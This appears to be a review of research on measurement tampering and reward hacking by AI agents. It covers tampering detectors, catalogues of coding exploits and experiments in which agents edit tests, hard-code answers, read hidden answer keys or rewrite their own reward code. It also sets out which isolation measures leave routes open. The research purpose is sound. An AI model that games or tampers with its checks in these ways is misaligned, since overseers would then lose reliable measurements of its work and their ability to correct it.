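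The second dataset contains stories, written by OpenAI's GPT-4 model, about an AI system that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. An auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and examines the transactions. In some stories, the system plans to fake the profit by building a copy of the bank's website, imitating a bank employee on the telephone and inventing customers. GPT-4 also decides what the auditor would find and whether the money is really there, so any mistakes it makes carry over into the labels. To make tampering harder to detect, the researchers included stories in which the system earns real money by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering, and stories in which hackers try to make a successful system look like a failure.

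The text properties dataset is more artificial. Each example contains a passage and a list of rules, such as "if the text is technical, add a reference to an action movie". If its condition is met, the last rule adds expressions of joy, predictions and a film reference, and the measurements check whether the rewritten passage contains each of these. The task is to determine whether that condition was met, but other rules may have added similar material.

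The function correctness dataset contains Python functions, each with between five and ten tests, and the question is whether each function is correct. In one simplified example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, so it passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. This is a fake positive, although nobody tampered with the tests. The dataset resembles the problem developers face today more closely than the others do, but it tests the detection of faulty programs that happen to pass rather than of agents that tamper with the measurements.

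### How the detectors work

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. The model had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, depending on the dataset. They then tried several ways to turn the model into a detector. Most use a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

- The evidence-of-tampering probe learns to separate trusted examples, which contain no tampering, from untrusted examples with conflicting measurements. It never sees the untrusted examples in which all the measurements agree. The hope is that it learns to recognize tampering in general, including tampering that succeeded completely.
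- The dirtiness probe learns to separate trusted positives from all untrusted positives, in the hope that the fake ones look stranger than the real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the direction in the activations that indicates whether all measurements are positive, and then trains a probe on the trusted set. Whatever still predicts the answer there may be the outcome itself.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model to predict the combined measurement, but leaves out untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive. The model then has less reason to connect signs of tampering with a positive result.

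The researchers compared these techniques with two simple baselines, which train the model to predict the combined measurement, either on the trusted set alone or on all the data. They also trained probes on the true labels to estimate the best result a detector could reach.

The score for each detector is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The score doesn't depend on how many fakes there are or on a cut-off between acceptable and suspicious ratings, but a developer who uses a detector has to choose a cut-off. For the diamond data, Roger and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the ratings and aimed for a cut-off that would let through 5 percent of the fakes. With the two best probes, it actually let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent. The researchers warn that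 choosing a cut-off may be harder on real data, where fakes may not form a single group.

### Where detection worked

On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about whether these came close to the probe trained on true labels. They write in their results that none did, but they describe all four as close in their summary table. The scores in their appendices are 0.93 for the evidence-of-tampering probe, 0.91 for the dirtiness probe and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. Whether 0.93 is close depends on whether one compares scores or errors. It is within 0.07 of the maximum score of 1, but it also means that the probe ranks 7 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. If the true-label probe scored 0.99, it would make a seventh as many errors.

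Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, repeated part of the experiment and got higher scores. For the evidence-of-tampering probe, they report 0.985 on diamonds and 0.961 on stories, and give the published results as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect the difference comes from small differences in how the two teams trained the underlying model, and they warn against direct comparisons. Even so, the gap on stories shows that these results can vary by 0.10 without any change to the method.

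In further tests on the diamond data, the detectors did about as well on kinds of action absent from their training data, and also when the researchers replaced Python keywords and other common words with random letters. The second result suggests that the detectors did not depend on knowledge of Python, but it also raises the possibility that they relied on patterns in how the researchers had generated the programs. The evaluation left out a confusing group of cases, half of the generated data, in which the diamond was safe but at least one reading would have been positive even without it.

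The evidence-of-tampering probe did best on the stories, although the published version fell well short of the nearly perfect true-label probe. The simple baselines and exclusion fine-tuning either failed or ranked fake positives above real ones. The evidence-of-tampering probe failed on a variant of the dataset in which each story stated whether the auditor would find conflicting readings or other evidence. Roger and colleagues think that it learned to detect "the overseer would find evidence" instead of "there is tampering". The two are the same in the probe's training data but differ exactly when tampering succeeds. Training the whole model from scratch to predict evidence of tampering worked much better on this variant, with some versions scoring 0.90 to 0.95.

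The other two datasets gave weaker results. On text properties, the evidence-of-tampering and dirtiness probes beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique beat the baselines.

This pattern partly fits the theory. In the diamond programs and the stories, conflicting readings are good evidence of tampering. They are weaker evidence in text properties, where one rule may add a film reference by coincidence, and in function correctness, where code with an honest mistake often passes some tests and fails others. But detection worked on the same two datasets where the models predicted measurements best, so the results from four datasets don't establish which difference mattered. Roger and colleagues also used the true labels to choose which techniques to feature in the main paper, so the reported techniques probably look somewhat better than techniques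 chosen without those labels would.

### Why the data do not contain a natural ratio

A table of real and fake positives looks like evidence about how often measurements mislead.

| Dataset | Real positives | Fake positives | Real for each fake | Do conflicting readings indicate tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 40% | 10% | 4 | Yes |
| Stories | 16% | 13% | 1.2 | Yes |
| Text properties | 20% | 2% | 10 | No |
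| Function correctness | 40% | 5% | 8 | No |

These are shares of the untrusted training data for diamonds and functions, and of all the training data for the other two datasets. Roger and colleagues chose them. For the diamond programs, they generated many examples and resampled them to get the shares they wanted. For function correctness, they picked shares that resembled the other datasets without discarding too much data. For text properties, they roughly doubled the number of examples with tampering. The diamond evaluation data contains 40 percent fakes instead of 10 percent, because fakes matter most for the score.

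The diamond programs come from 29 "easy" and 76 "hard" templates for actions, but these counts don't show that actions that allow tampering outnumber harmless ones by more than two to one. The researchers wrote all the templates by hand and sorted them so that the easy ones could never produce a fake positive. Filling in the templates gives thousands of different actions, and splitting one template into two would change the count without changing what a program can do. In addition, a random generator chose the actions, so no agent in the experiment was trying to get a positive reading.

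The proportion of fake to real positives still affects the results. When fake positives were relatively common in the diamond data, probing after concept erasure overtook both the evidence-of-tampering and dirtiness probes. A developer would not know the proportion in advance, so Roger and colleagues recommend using techniques that work across the whole range, or combining several.

### Whether important tasks have robust measurements

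All of this assumes that a developer can find several measurements that are reliable as long as nobody tampers with them. One reviewer doubts that such measurements exist for most of the important tasks people will want advanced AI to do. The reviewer also finds the line between measurement tampering and other specification gaming too blurred, and the doubling function is an example of this problem.

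Roger and colleagues' favourite example is a power plant. An AI system that runs the plant could cheat by hacking the electricity meters, or by buying electricity and reselling it. Records of fuel deliveries, the plant's own meters and the grid operator's readings would all have to match the output it claimed. Several organizations hold these records, so there may be no single point where the AI could falsify them all, though a control system that supplied all the figures would be one.

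Research is harder to measure. The paper uses the example of AI systems that work on AI safety and have good but inexplicable intuitions about it. If people can recognize a good result only once the whole problem is solved, they can't use short-term measurements to check whether the system is making an effort, even with a perfect tampering detector. Roger and colleagues accept that their approach covers only short-term, concrete outcomes that people can recognize, and that measuring some of these several times may be too expensive. They still expect it to be enough for many tasks. The reviewer's objection seems right for research, strategy and other work whose quality takes years to show. It is weaker for tasks with physical or financial results, which leave traces in many places anyway.

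Software falls somewhere in between. A developer can add hidden tests, crash reports and a second reviewer, but a broken program can still pass every test if the tests are all based on the programmer's misunderstanding. More tests of the same kind do not fix this, just as three cameras with the same flaw are little better than one.

### Later detection methods

Daniels and colleagues tried a method that does not rely on conflicting measurements. They train two classifiers to be right on the trusted examples but to disagree on some of the untrusted ones. If this works, one classifier tracks the measurements and the other tracks the outcome. Since the untrusted data contain fake positives but almost no fake negatives, the classifier that outputs "no" where the two disagree should be tracking the outcome. The method came within 0.01 of the evidence-of-tampering probe on diamonds and clearly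 beat the simple baselines on stories, though the probe remained the best on both. The method may be more useful against a skilled agent whose tampering never partly fails, since the probe would then have no conflicting readings to learn from.

Other researchers have continued with mechanistic anomaly detection, the more general idea from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for any output that a model produced in an unusual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested many detectors on models that follow different rules in different contexts. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers conclude that the approach might be good enough for low-stakes uses but needs better detectors and better tests for anything more. ARC has changed its plans, and *A Mike's-Eye View of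 ARC's Research* explains that earlier public accounts leave out much of what is now central. ARC now hopes to record structure as a model acquires it during training, and use it to estimate how the model will behave.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much stronger results with a different kind of detector. They make many copies of a trained model, each with small random changes to its parameters. For each copy, they record how well it handles a set of trusted inputs and how strongly it still favours the original model's answer to a new input. If two inputs rely on the same internal machinery, changes that damage one answer tend to damage the other, so the two records rise and fall together. If the new input's record correlates only weakly with those of the trusted inputs, the model probably used different internal machinery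 to answer it.

They tested this on backdoors, hidden rules that an attacker trains into a model and that take effect only when a trigger appears. In one test, a language model insulted users whose biographies suggested they were software engineers and answered everyone else normally. The new method separated triggered from normal inputs with a score of 0.98, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, while the best of four detectors that examine internal activations scored 0.76. On backdoored image models, the new method averaged 0.93 and the best earlier method 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 means that a defence changed nothing and 1 means that it stopped the attack without reducing accuracy. The advantage was small (0.63 against 0.59) when the attacker had altered only one training image in a thousand. The researchers also set each detector's cut-off where it gave the best result, which nobody could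 do in practice.

A backdoor is a convenient substitute for tampering because researchers know exactly where it is, but it may be easier to detect. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor added to a normally working model must use parts of the network that matter little for ordinary answers, or it would harm performance and attract attention. A model that predicts tampered measurements has no such separate part, because it also needs its representations of cameras, vaults and thieves to predict real positives. Real positives in the untrusted set are also unusual, because the plans are harder, so a detector that flags everything unusual would reject good work. Keenan and colleagues did not test their method on measurement tampering. It also requires trusted examples in which the model gave the right answer for the right reason, and it needs more computation than inspecting the activations.

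None of these experiments tests an agent that learns to evade the detector. The four datasets are fixed, and Roger and colleagues list the lack of pressure to avoid detection as a main limitation. Keenan and colleagues come somewhat closer with a backdoored model that was penalized in training whenever its activations revealed the trigger. The four detectors that examine activations scored between 0.37 and 0.91 on this model, and the new method scored 1.00. But the new method does not use activations, so the penalty did not train the model to evade it. If developers lower an agent's reward whenever a detector raises an alarm, the detector becomes part of the measuring channel, and the agent can raise its reward by fooling it.

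## Catalogues of exploits: how many kinds are known and where they act

Roger and colleagues wrote their tampering templates by hand. Other researchers have collected exploits that AI agents have used or might use and sorted them into kinds, which is the closest anyone has come to counting routes directly. Most of the catalogued exploits are task-side shortcuts. A minority act on the measuring channel, and the size of that minority depends heavily on who draws up the categories. None of the catalogues divides honest solutions into kinds, so they can't show whether there are more kinds of exploit than kinds of honest solution.

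### Fifty-four kinds of coding exploit

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) give the most finely divided catalogue in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They extended an earlier taxonomy with behaviours that other researchers had reported, which gave 54 kinds in ten broader categories. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic coding sessions, some with a particular kind of hack and others that were honest but took effort to recognize as honest. Three software engineers reviewed the sessions and accepted about 81 percent. The resulting dataset, TRACE, contains 517 trajectories (step-by-step records of a run), 249 of them honest. Because a model wrote the sessions to order, the number of trajectories of each kind is not evidence of how often agents behave that way, and only the list of kinds is useful for counting routes.

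Deshpande and colleagues group the kinds of exploit by target. Seventeen target the evaluation infrastructure, 11 the runtime system, 16 the properties of the solution's code and 9 the sources of information. (The definitions appear to add up to 53, one short of the stated total.) By these labels, just over half the kinds (the first two groups, 28 of 53) target the systems that run and evaluate the program.

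Of the 17 kinds that target the evaluation infrastructure, 11 leave the tests unchanged. One of these 11 is hard-coding the answers to known tests, which is a task-side shortcut. The table below sorts the kinds by what the agent changes. The sorting is this reference's own, and others would place some kinds differently.

| Category | Measurement side | Task side | Depends on the goal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
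| Test modification | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test case targeting | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage gaming | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Degenerate implementations | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Complexity gaming | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Style manipulation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Information leakage | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Tool abuse | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Runtime manipulation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Timing and resource exploitation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
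| Total | 9 | 18 | 20 | 6 |

Twenty kinds of exploit are hacks only if the developer wants more than working code. Ten of these involve clumsy or slow programs, and the other ten involve getting the answer from a hint, a web search or another outside source. The second group includes mining the task description for clues, which is hard to distinguish from reading the instructions carefully.

The definitions of the six unclear kinds don't specify what the agent changes. In cache poisoning, for example, the agent fills a store of saved results with the expected answers in advance. This is a shortcut if only the submitted program uses the store, but it is tampering if the test runner relies on it. Even if all six belong on the measurement side, that side has 15 kinds, fewer than the 18 clear task-side shortcuts. So the measurement side has a majority when the list is sorted by target, but a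 minority when it is sorted by what the agent changes.

Merging categories can hide the distinction. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven datasets, including TRACE, under six categories and 14 subcategories. Two of the six, reward tampering and environment exploitation, act on the measurement. But a third, evaluation gaming, includes both changing the tests and hard-coding answers, so the category totals don't separate tampering from shortcuts. The totals also depend on which datasets existed. The main evaluation has 5,021 examples, including honest ones for comparison. The two tampering categories account for 377 of these, and gaming the style of an answer accounts for 2,261.

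Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a set of 1,000 agent runs for testing AI judges, has 469 runs of "harness-level" cheating and 373 of "task-level" reward hacking. The higher harness count doesn't show that measurement-side exploits are more common. The harness label takes precedence, so a judge's answer about task-level hacking doesn't count in a run with a leak from the harness. A leak can also give an agent the answers without altering any measurement, so "harness-level" cheating isn't always measurement-side.

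### Exploits from agents under instructions to cheat

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected exploits by having agents look for them. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which agents use a command line to work on problems such as system administration and machine learning. They added an instruction to each task telling the agent to find ways to pass the verifier, the program that checks the result, without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 runs, 395 tasks looked hackable. Further runs, automated classification and manual spot checks confirmed 331 of them, about 18 percent of the original tasks.

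Three models, instructed to cheat, made 6,289 attempts on the narrowed set of tasks. Of these, 3,632 were successful hacks, 1,216 were honest solutions and 1,441 earned no reward. The dataset also has 2,352 successful honest runs for comparison. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out that the agents in those runs were not told to cheat, so the ratio of hacks to honest runs is not a natural cheating rate.

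Bercovich and colleagues label each hack with one or more of 11 kinds. The last column applies the same sorting as before.

| Kind | Hacks with this label | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Program with no real logic | 2,243 | Task side |
| Made-up output | 1,071 | Task side |
| Loophole in the stated constraints | 849 | Task side |
| Reading the verifier or the answer key | 529 | Doubtful |
| Replacing system tools or libraries | 428 | Measurement side |
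| Trivially simple method that happens to pass | 339 | Task side |
| Changing shared state | 322 | Doubtful |
| Dead code that satisfies a text check | 312 | Task side |
| Manipulating timers, counters or scoring | 236 | Measurement side |
| Weakening security while reporting compliance | 80 | Doubtful |
| Presenting an exploit as legitimate | 38 | Doubtful |

The labels overlap, so adding them up counts some hacks twice. The two clear measurement-side kinds have 664 labels between them, but these could cover as few as 428 hacks if the same runs often carry both. The share of hacks with a clear measurement-side label is therefore between 12 and 18 percent. Adding every doubtful label and assuming no overlap raises the share to 45 percent.

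Reading an answer key is the largest kind of exploit that is hard to classify. Reading changes nothing in the measuring channel, so it is a task-side shortcut if the agent then just submits the answers. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI systems, also treats "solution contamination" as a different kind of cheating from "grader gaming". But an agent that reads the verifier's source code may be preparing to tamper with it. Changing shared state is hard to classify because the state may belong to the task or to the check. Presenting an exploit as legitimate raises the score only if somebody reads the explanation, and it then acts on the evaluator.

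The most common label, "program with no real logic", describes what the agent submitted but doesn't explain why it passed. An empty program might pass because the tests are weak, or because the agent also replaced a tool that the tests rely on. In the second case the hack should carry both labels, so the accuracy of the 12 to 18 percent range depends on the accuracy of the labelling.

The most common kind appears in 62 percent of the hacks and the rarest in 1 percent, so the number of kinds on each side is a poor guide to how much of the cheating falls there.

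### Listing the routes before an agent runs

A developer would rather know about these routes before an agent finds them. *BenchShield* describes a system that lists them from a task's files, using a graph much like the causal graphs of the coding example. Its nodes are files, programs and other components, and its edges are operations such as reading, writing, submitting and scoring. The system builds the graph from the task's files and the settings of the platform that runs it. It then applies taint analysis, a technique from computer security that marks a source of influence and follows the mark wherever it can spread:

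1. The system marks four sources of influence: anything the agent controls, protected information, failures, and material left over from earlier runs.
2. It spreads each mark along the edges, keeping track of the stage of the run, because a file that the agent can change before scoring may be harmless afterwards.
3. Language models read the files for facts that the code alone does not reveal, such as a set-up file that contains an answer. They may add marks and edges but not delete any.
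4. The system reports a route whenever a mark reaches a place where it should not be.

Seven conditions for a trustworthy score determine where a mark should not be. The system can check the first six from the structure of the run, but the seventh requires judging what the task means. The last column again uses this reference's sorting.

| Condition | Example of a failure | Where the failure acts |
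|---|---|---|
| Protected material stays hidden | The agent reads the answers | Task side |
| The agent cannot control the evaluator's files | The agent changes a test | Measurement side |
| Only declared work reaches the evaluator | An extra file affects the scoring | Measurement side |
| The score comes from a trusted source | The agent writes the recorded score | Measurement side |
| Failures do not count as success | A crashed test counts as a pass | Measurement side |
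| Nothing improper passes between runs or leaks through feedback | An old answer is still there | Either |
| A pass means what the designer intended | A weak test accepts a useless program | Usually task side |

To test the system, the researchers needed exploits that agents had actually used. They drew on more than 31,000 public runs from three agent benchmarks and assembled 456 trajectories with complete records, some with exploits that agents found unprompted and some with elicited ones. Three annotators reviewed every trajectory and found 419 separate episodes of reward hacking across 314 of them. Agents usually began with honest work, and the median first attempt at an exploit came 60 percent of the way through a run. This timing is consistent with agents turning to exploits when honest work proves difficult, but the annotators recorded visible triggers, not motives.

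The most common exploits differed across the three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 3, agents mostly exploited weak success criteria or took control of the evaluator's files. On SkillsBench, they mostly read protected material or exploited weak criteria. On ClawsBench, nearly all the episodes involved reading protected material, so someone who looked only at that benchmark would conclude that agents hardly ever tamper.

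The list of routes covered most of what agents had done. A single exploit may depend on several weaknesses in sequence, and the analysis often found the whole sequence.

| Benchmark | Complete sequences found, five passes | Complete sequences found, average single pass | Exact channels found, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 77% | 66% | 43% |
| SkillsBench | 88% | 73% | 67% |
| ClawsBench | 100% | 95% | 78% |

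The 100 percent is less impressive than it looks, because ClawsBench's twelve tasks are variants of a single environment. The drop in the last column shows that the analysis can recognize the type of weakness without identifying the particular channel the agent used. This matters for counting because two channels of the same type are two routes. An older scanner that uses a fixed list of eight types of flaw found only 23 percent of the complete sequences on Terminal-Bench 3 and 25 percent on SkillsBench. The number of routes counted in a new task therefore depends on the search method as well as the task.

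Even the better list can include routes that no agent could complete, because the analysis deliberately errs on the side of inclusion. It also misses some real routes. In one SkillsBench run, an agent used a service that belonged to the evaluation platform and did not appear in the task's files. In two other runs, the exploit was inside the files the agent had to submit, so only someone who examined their contents could recognize it. The annotators could not fit 43 percent of the enabling conditions into their categories. About half of these cases were attempts that relied on a weakness the verifier did not have, but another fifth shared a real weakness that was missing from the taxonomy.

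Exploits with several steps make it harder to say where a route acts. In the labelled sequences, reading protected material was the first step 69 times and the last step 4 times. An untrusted score or a failure that counted as success was the first step 5 times and the last step 77 times. Sorting the sequences by their last step would therefore show far more corruption of scores than sorting them by their first. Sorting by the first mechanism that the agent changes, as in the coding example, is consistent, but it groups a sequence that begins with changing a file and ends with a false score with one that only changes the file.

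### What isolation removes

*BenchShield* also examines how many of the recorded routes would close under six standard protections, each used alone. The most effective is to run the verifier in a separate environment that receives only the files the agent is supposed to submit. For each of the first four conditions in the table, this would have closed every recorded route in 82 to 95 percent of the tasks where agents had broken that condition. On the first condition, hiding the verifier's files until scoring begins would have been nearly as effective. Making the task files read-only would have protected a third of the tasks in which agents took control of the evaluator's files, and running the agent with fewer privileges would have protected about half. Blocking network access would have closed only 2 percent of the exposure, because most of the exploits were local.

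None of the six protections helps with failures that count as success or with weak success criteria. Both depend on how the verifier scores a result, and a separate verifier with a bad test will still accept a bad program. Isolation therefore removes most of the routes through the measurement but leaves the largest group of task-side shortcuts in place.

The large effect of this one protection supports the earlier point that exploits with a shared requirement should not count as independent. Most of the episodes in which agents took control of the evaluator's files required write access to those files. But exploits share this requirement more within a task than across tasks. Bercovich and colleagues found that the exploits in their collection were specific to each task, and fixing the common evaluation software would not remove them.

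The percentages also come from past runs, in which no agent could respond to the protection. An agent that can't change the verifier's files might instead look for a failure that counts as success or exploit a weak test.

### Older examples from games and simulators

Before agents could edit their own tests, the standard catalogue was the list of specification-gaming examples that Krakovna and colleagues described in 2020. One copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries from 1983 to 2021. Under the same sorting, only four of them clearly act on the measurement. A program-repair system deleted the files that held the expected output. A robot hand blocked the evaluator's view of an object. Another robot kept a wall sensor active without the intended contact. Eurisko, an AI program from the 1980s, earned credit by falsely listing itself as the author of valuable items.

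About eight more entries are doubtful. In five of these, the agent exploited mistakes in a learned model of the reward without altering the model. In another, a robot vacuum cleaner that lost reward for hitting its bumper sensors learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back. The sensors worked correctly but could not detect collisions there. The remaining 50 or so entries are exploits of game rules, simulated physics or badly chosen scores.

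Tampering may be rare on this list because the agents had little opportunity for it. Most ran in simulators, and Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent in a sandboxed simulator can't affect the specification of its task. They discuss tampering mainly through hypothetical cases, such as a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Coding agents that can edit their tests do have an opportunity to tamper.

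The difference between four in 62 and the 12 to 18 percent in *Terminal Wrench* still doesn't show that tampering is becoming more common. Volunteers submitted many of the older examples through a public form, and people are more likely to submit surprising or funny ones. The list is also divided unevenly. Seven entries describe creatures that evolved in simulations, while a single entry on a game of hide-and-seek contains four separate tricks. The list would have 56 entries if the creatures were merged into one, or 65 if the tricks were listed separately.

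### What the totals leave out

All these catalogues classify exploits in detail but barely classify honest work. Bercovich and colleagues sort their hacks into 11 kinds but don't sort their successful honest runs, though they have 3,568 of them, almost as many as the hacks. Comparing 11 kinds of hack with one kind of honest run would reflect only that choice of description. *BenchShield* checks that each task has at least one honest path to the reward, which is enough for its purposes.

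Selection also makes exploits look more common than they are. Every task in *Terminal Wrench* is there because an agent managed to hack it. The share of tasks that qualified, 18 percent, tells us more about how common exploits are than anything inside the dataset. In the other 82 percent, Bercovich and colleagues confirmed no exploits, despite averaging more than 20 attempts per task with agents instructed to cheat. Failing to find an exploit does not prove that none exists, and stronger agents would probably find more. But if measurement-side routes were as plentiful as the claim about counting suggests, we would expect these agents to have found one in more of the tasks.

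*BenchShield* found reward hacking in 69 percent of the 456 trajectories that annotators labelled. Some of these contained elicited exploits, and the figure does not cover all of the 31,000 runs from which the researchers drew most of the labelled trajectories, so the paper overstates the evidence when it presents the figure as confirmation of the scale of the problem. A task with a known exploit can also produce honest runs. In the data-matching task where one agent downloaded the hidden answers, another built a working solution from the data provided and received the same reward.

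Given the same instruction to cheat in *Terminal Wrench*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42 percent of its attempts, compared with 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost the same number of tasks. The balance of hacks and honest solutions in a catalogue depends heavily on which model is used to build it, so evidence about what agents prefer has to come from experiments that leave them free to choose.

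Catalogues also include only the exploits that somebody recognized, and some kinds are easier to recognize than others. On TRACE, language models were fairly good at identifying changes to tests but much worse at identifying style manipulation and leaked information, neither of which is a measurement-side exploit. When Bercovich and colleagues rewrote the agents' reasoning to remove any mention of hacking, detection fell most for trivially simple methods and loopholes in the constraints, which are task-side shortcuts. When the *BenchShield* researchers gave a language model only the task, the transcript and the outcome of 40 runs, it labelled 36 percent correctly, missing most of the exploits and flagging most of the honest runs. If catalogues overlook subtle shortcuts more often than obvious tampering, the true share of measurement-side exploits is even lower than the share in the tallies.

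## Experiments and evaluations: which routes AI agents take

Catalogues don't show which routes agents prefer, so researchers have run experiments in which an agent can reach a high score in several ways. *RewardHackingAgents* covers three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of short texts. An agent edits the files in a workspace, and the edited code then trains a model and reports the model's score on test data. The agent can raise that score by changing the evaluation script, which is a measurement-side route. It can also make the training code read the test data, which is a task-side shortcut because the evaluation script still works normally.

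The researchers left both routes open, closed each separately, and then closed both. To close the first, they scored every run with a clean copy of the evaluation script from outside the workspace. To close the second, they blocked the training code from reading the test files. They tested a scripted attacker that always tries both routes and ordinary agents whose prompt only asked them to improve the score. The table gives the share of runs in which each route succeeded.

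| Routes left open | Attacker: tampering | Attacker: leakage | Ordinary agents: tampering | Ordinary agents: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Test data only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Evaluator only | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary agents did not switch routes when the evaluator was locked, and they made no recorded attempt to read the test data, which was still open. This is only weak evidence that locks do not displace cheating, because the agents ran on TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both poor performers by current standards, and the experiment did not train them to look for a second route when the first one failed. The abstract describes tampering attempts as eliminated, but the results show only that successful tampering fell to zero, so the agents may not have reacted to the lock and may have kept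 editing a script that no longer affected their score.

The 50 percent figure counts any change to the evaluation script as an attempt to tamper, whatever its purpose, though the edits did inflate the reported scores. Half of the ordinary runs used one agent design and half used another, so the rate would be exactly one half if one design always edited the script and the other never did. In that case, the rate would reflect how the researchers built the agents more than any tendency in the language models.

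The best-known earlier experiment found a far lower rate. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, starting with flattery. When they then gave it a task in which it could rewrite the code that computed its own reward, it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14 percent. The study showed that training on simple gaming can lead to tampering that nobody had rewarded. But the two rates measure different things, since a machine-learning engineer has many ordinary reasons to open an evaluation script and few to rewrite a reward function.

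### Reading an answer, hard-coding it or changing the test

Stronger agents often read hidden material. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agents on ten categories of task. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, contains a clue that leads to an opportunity to cheat, and has a definition of which act counts as cheating. In one task, a manager wants to assess the agent's skill at designing proteins, and a leftover log mentions a colleague's accepted designs. Opening the designs counts as cheating, but noticing the log does not. The average cheating rate across the ten categories ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

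In eight of CheatBench's categories, the main form of cheating is obtaining reference material, such as another candidate's story, the coordinates of a photograph or the existing fix for a software bug. In board games, it is asking a chess or Go engine for moves. Only the sycophancy category, in which the agent shifts a probability estimate towards what the user believes, comes close to influencing an evaluator. Several categories also count attempts to falsify a score, but they don't separate these from reading the answers. CheatBench therefore provides good evidence that agents take task-side shortcuts, but very little evidence of how often they would tamper.

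*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents in a setting where they could take either kind of route. For each of 154 hard programming-contest problems, the agent got a folder with four files: the problem, a template for the solution, a set of tests and the script that runs them. It had ten minutes and could edit everything. It could take a task-side shortcut by hard-coding the expected answers, or tamper with the tests or the script. The researchers tried three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding up their runs gives these totals.

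| What the agent did | Sound problems (435 runs) | Problems with faulty tests (27 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 258 | 5 |
| Honest but incorrect | 136 | 10 |
| Rough method that works on some inputs | 31 | 3 |
| Hard-coded answers | 4 | 9 |
| Changed the tests or the script | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted the script after passing | 5 | 0 |

Agents hard-coded answers 13 times and changed the testing procedure once. In that case, Gemini edited the testing script to correct supposed errors in its handling of input and output, and also removed the time limit. Gemini's program was correct and passed the original tests, so the tampering had no benefit. Nor did the five deletions, also by Gemini. Gabor and colleagues think Gemini had learned to clean up test files it had created itself.

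The faulty tests either accept only one of several valid answers or include a case that contradicts the problem statement, so a program that solves the stated problem may be unable to pass. On these problems, 33 percent of runs involved hard-coding or altered tests, compared with about 1 percent on the sound problems. The agents had the same files and permissions in both cases, so the number of routes around the goal was the same. However, only nine problems were faulty, and a user would arguably want an agent to fix a test that rejects a correct answer.

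Gabor and colleagues compare this with ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini in which the tests are deliberately wrong or contradict each other. GPT-5 cheated in about 0 percent of runs on similar problems in ImpossibleBench, compared with 44 percent on the faulty problems in EvilGenie. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were about 5 percent and 33 percent. Yet agents edited tests much more often in ImpossibleBench, even though they were instructed not to. Gabor and colleagues suggest that agents are more willing to hard-code a correct but unexpected answer than a plainly false one, and that editing a wrong test makes more sense than editing an overly strict one. If they are right, the kind of fault in the test influences which route an agent takes, even when both routes are open.

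Roth and colleagues found that models were similarly reluctant to alter things in two-player games. In eight games, a folder contained one file that revealed the opponent's instructions and another whose contents the opponent would see on its next turn. Twelve models read the instructions in 17.5 percent of runs on average but wrote to the second file in only 3.8 percent. The rates varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 read in 60 percent of runs and wrote in 5.7 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did both about a third of the time. Neither act changes the score directly, so the comparison is only an analogy for tampering, but it does keep the number of routes equal, with one for reading and one for writing.

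### Gridworlds and the first route that works

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted nine gridworlds from 2017 into text so that language models could play them. The gridworlds where the problem is a badly specified goal have an observed reward and a hidden one that records what the designers want. Tomato Watering is a rare example with a true measurement-side route. The agent should water plants, but it can instead step onto a bucket that makes every tomato look watered.

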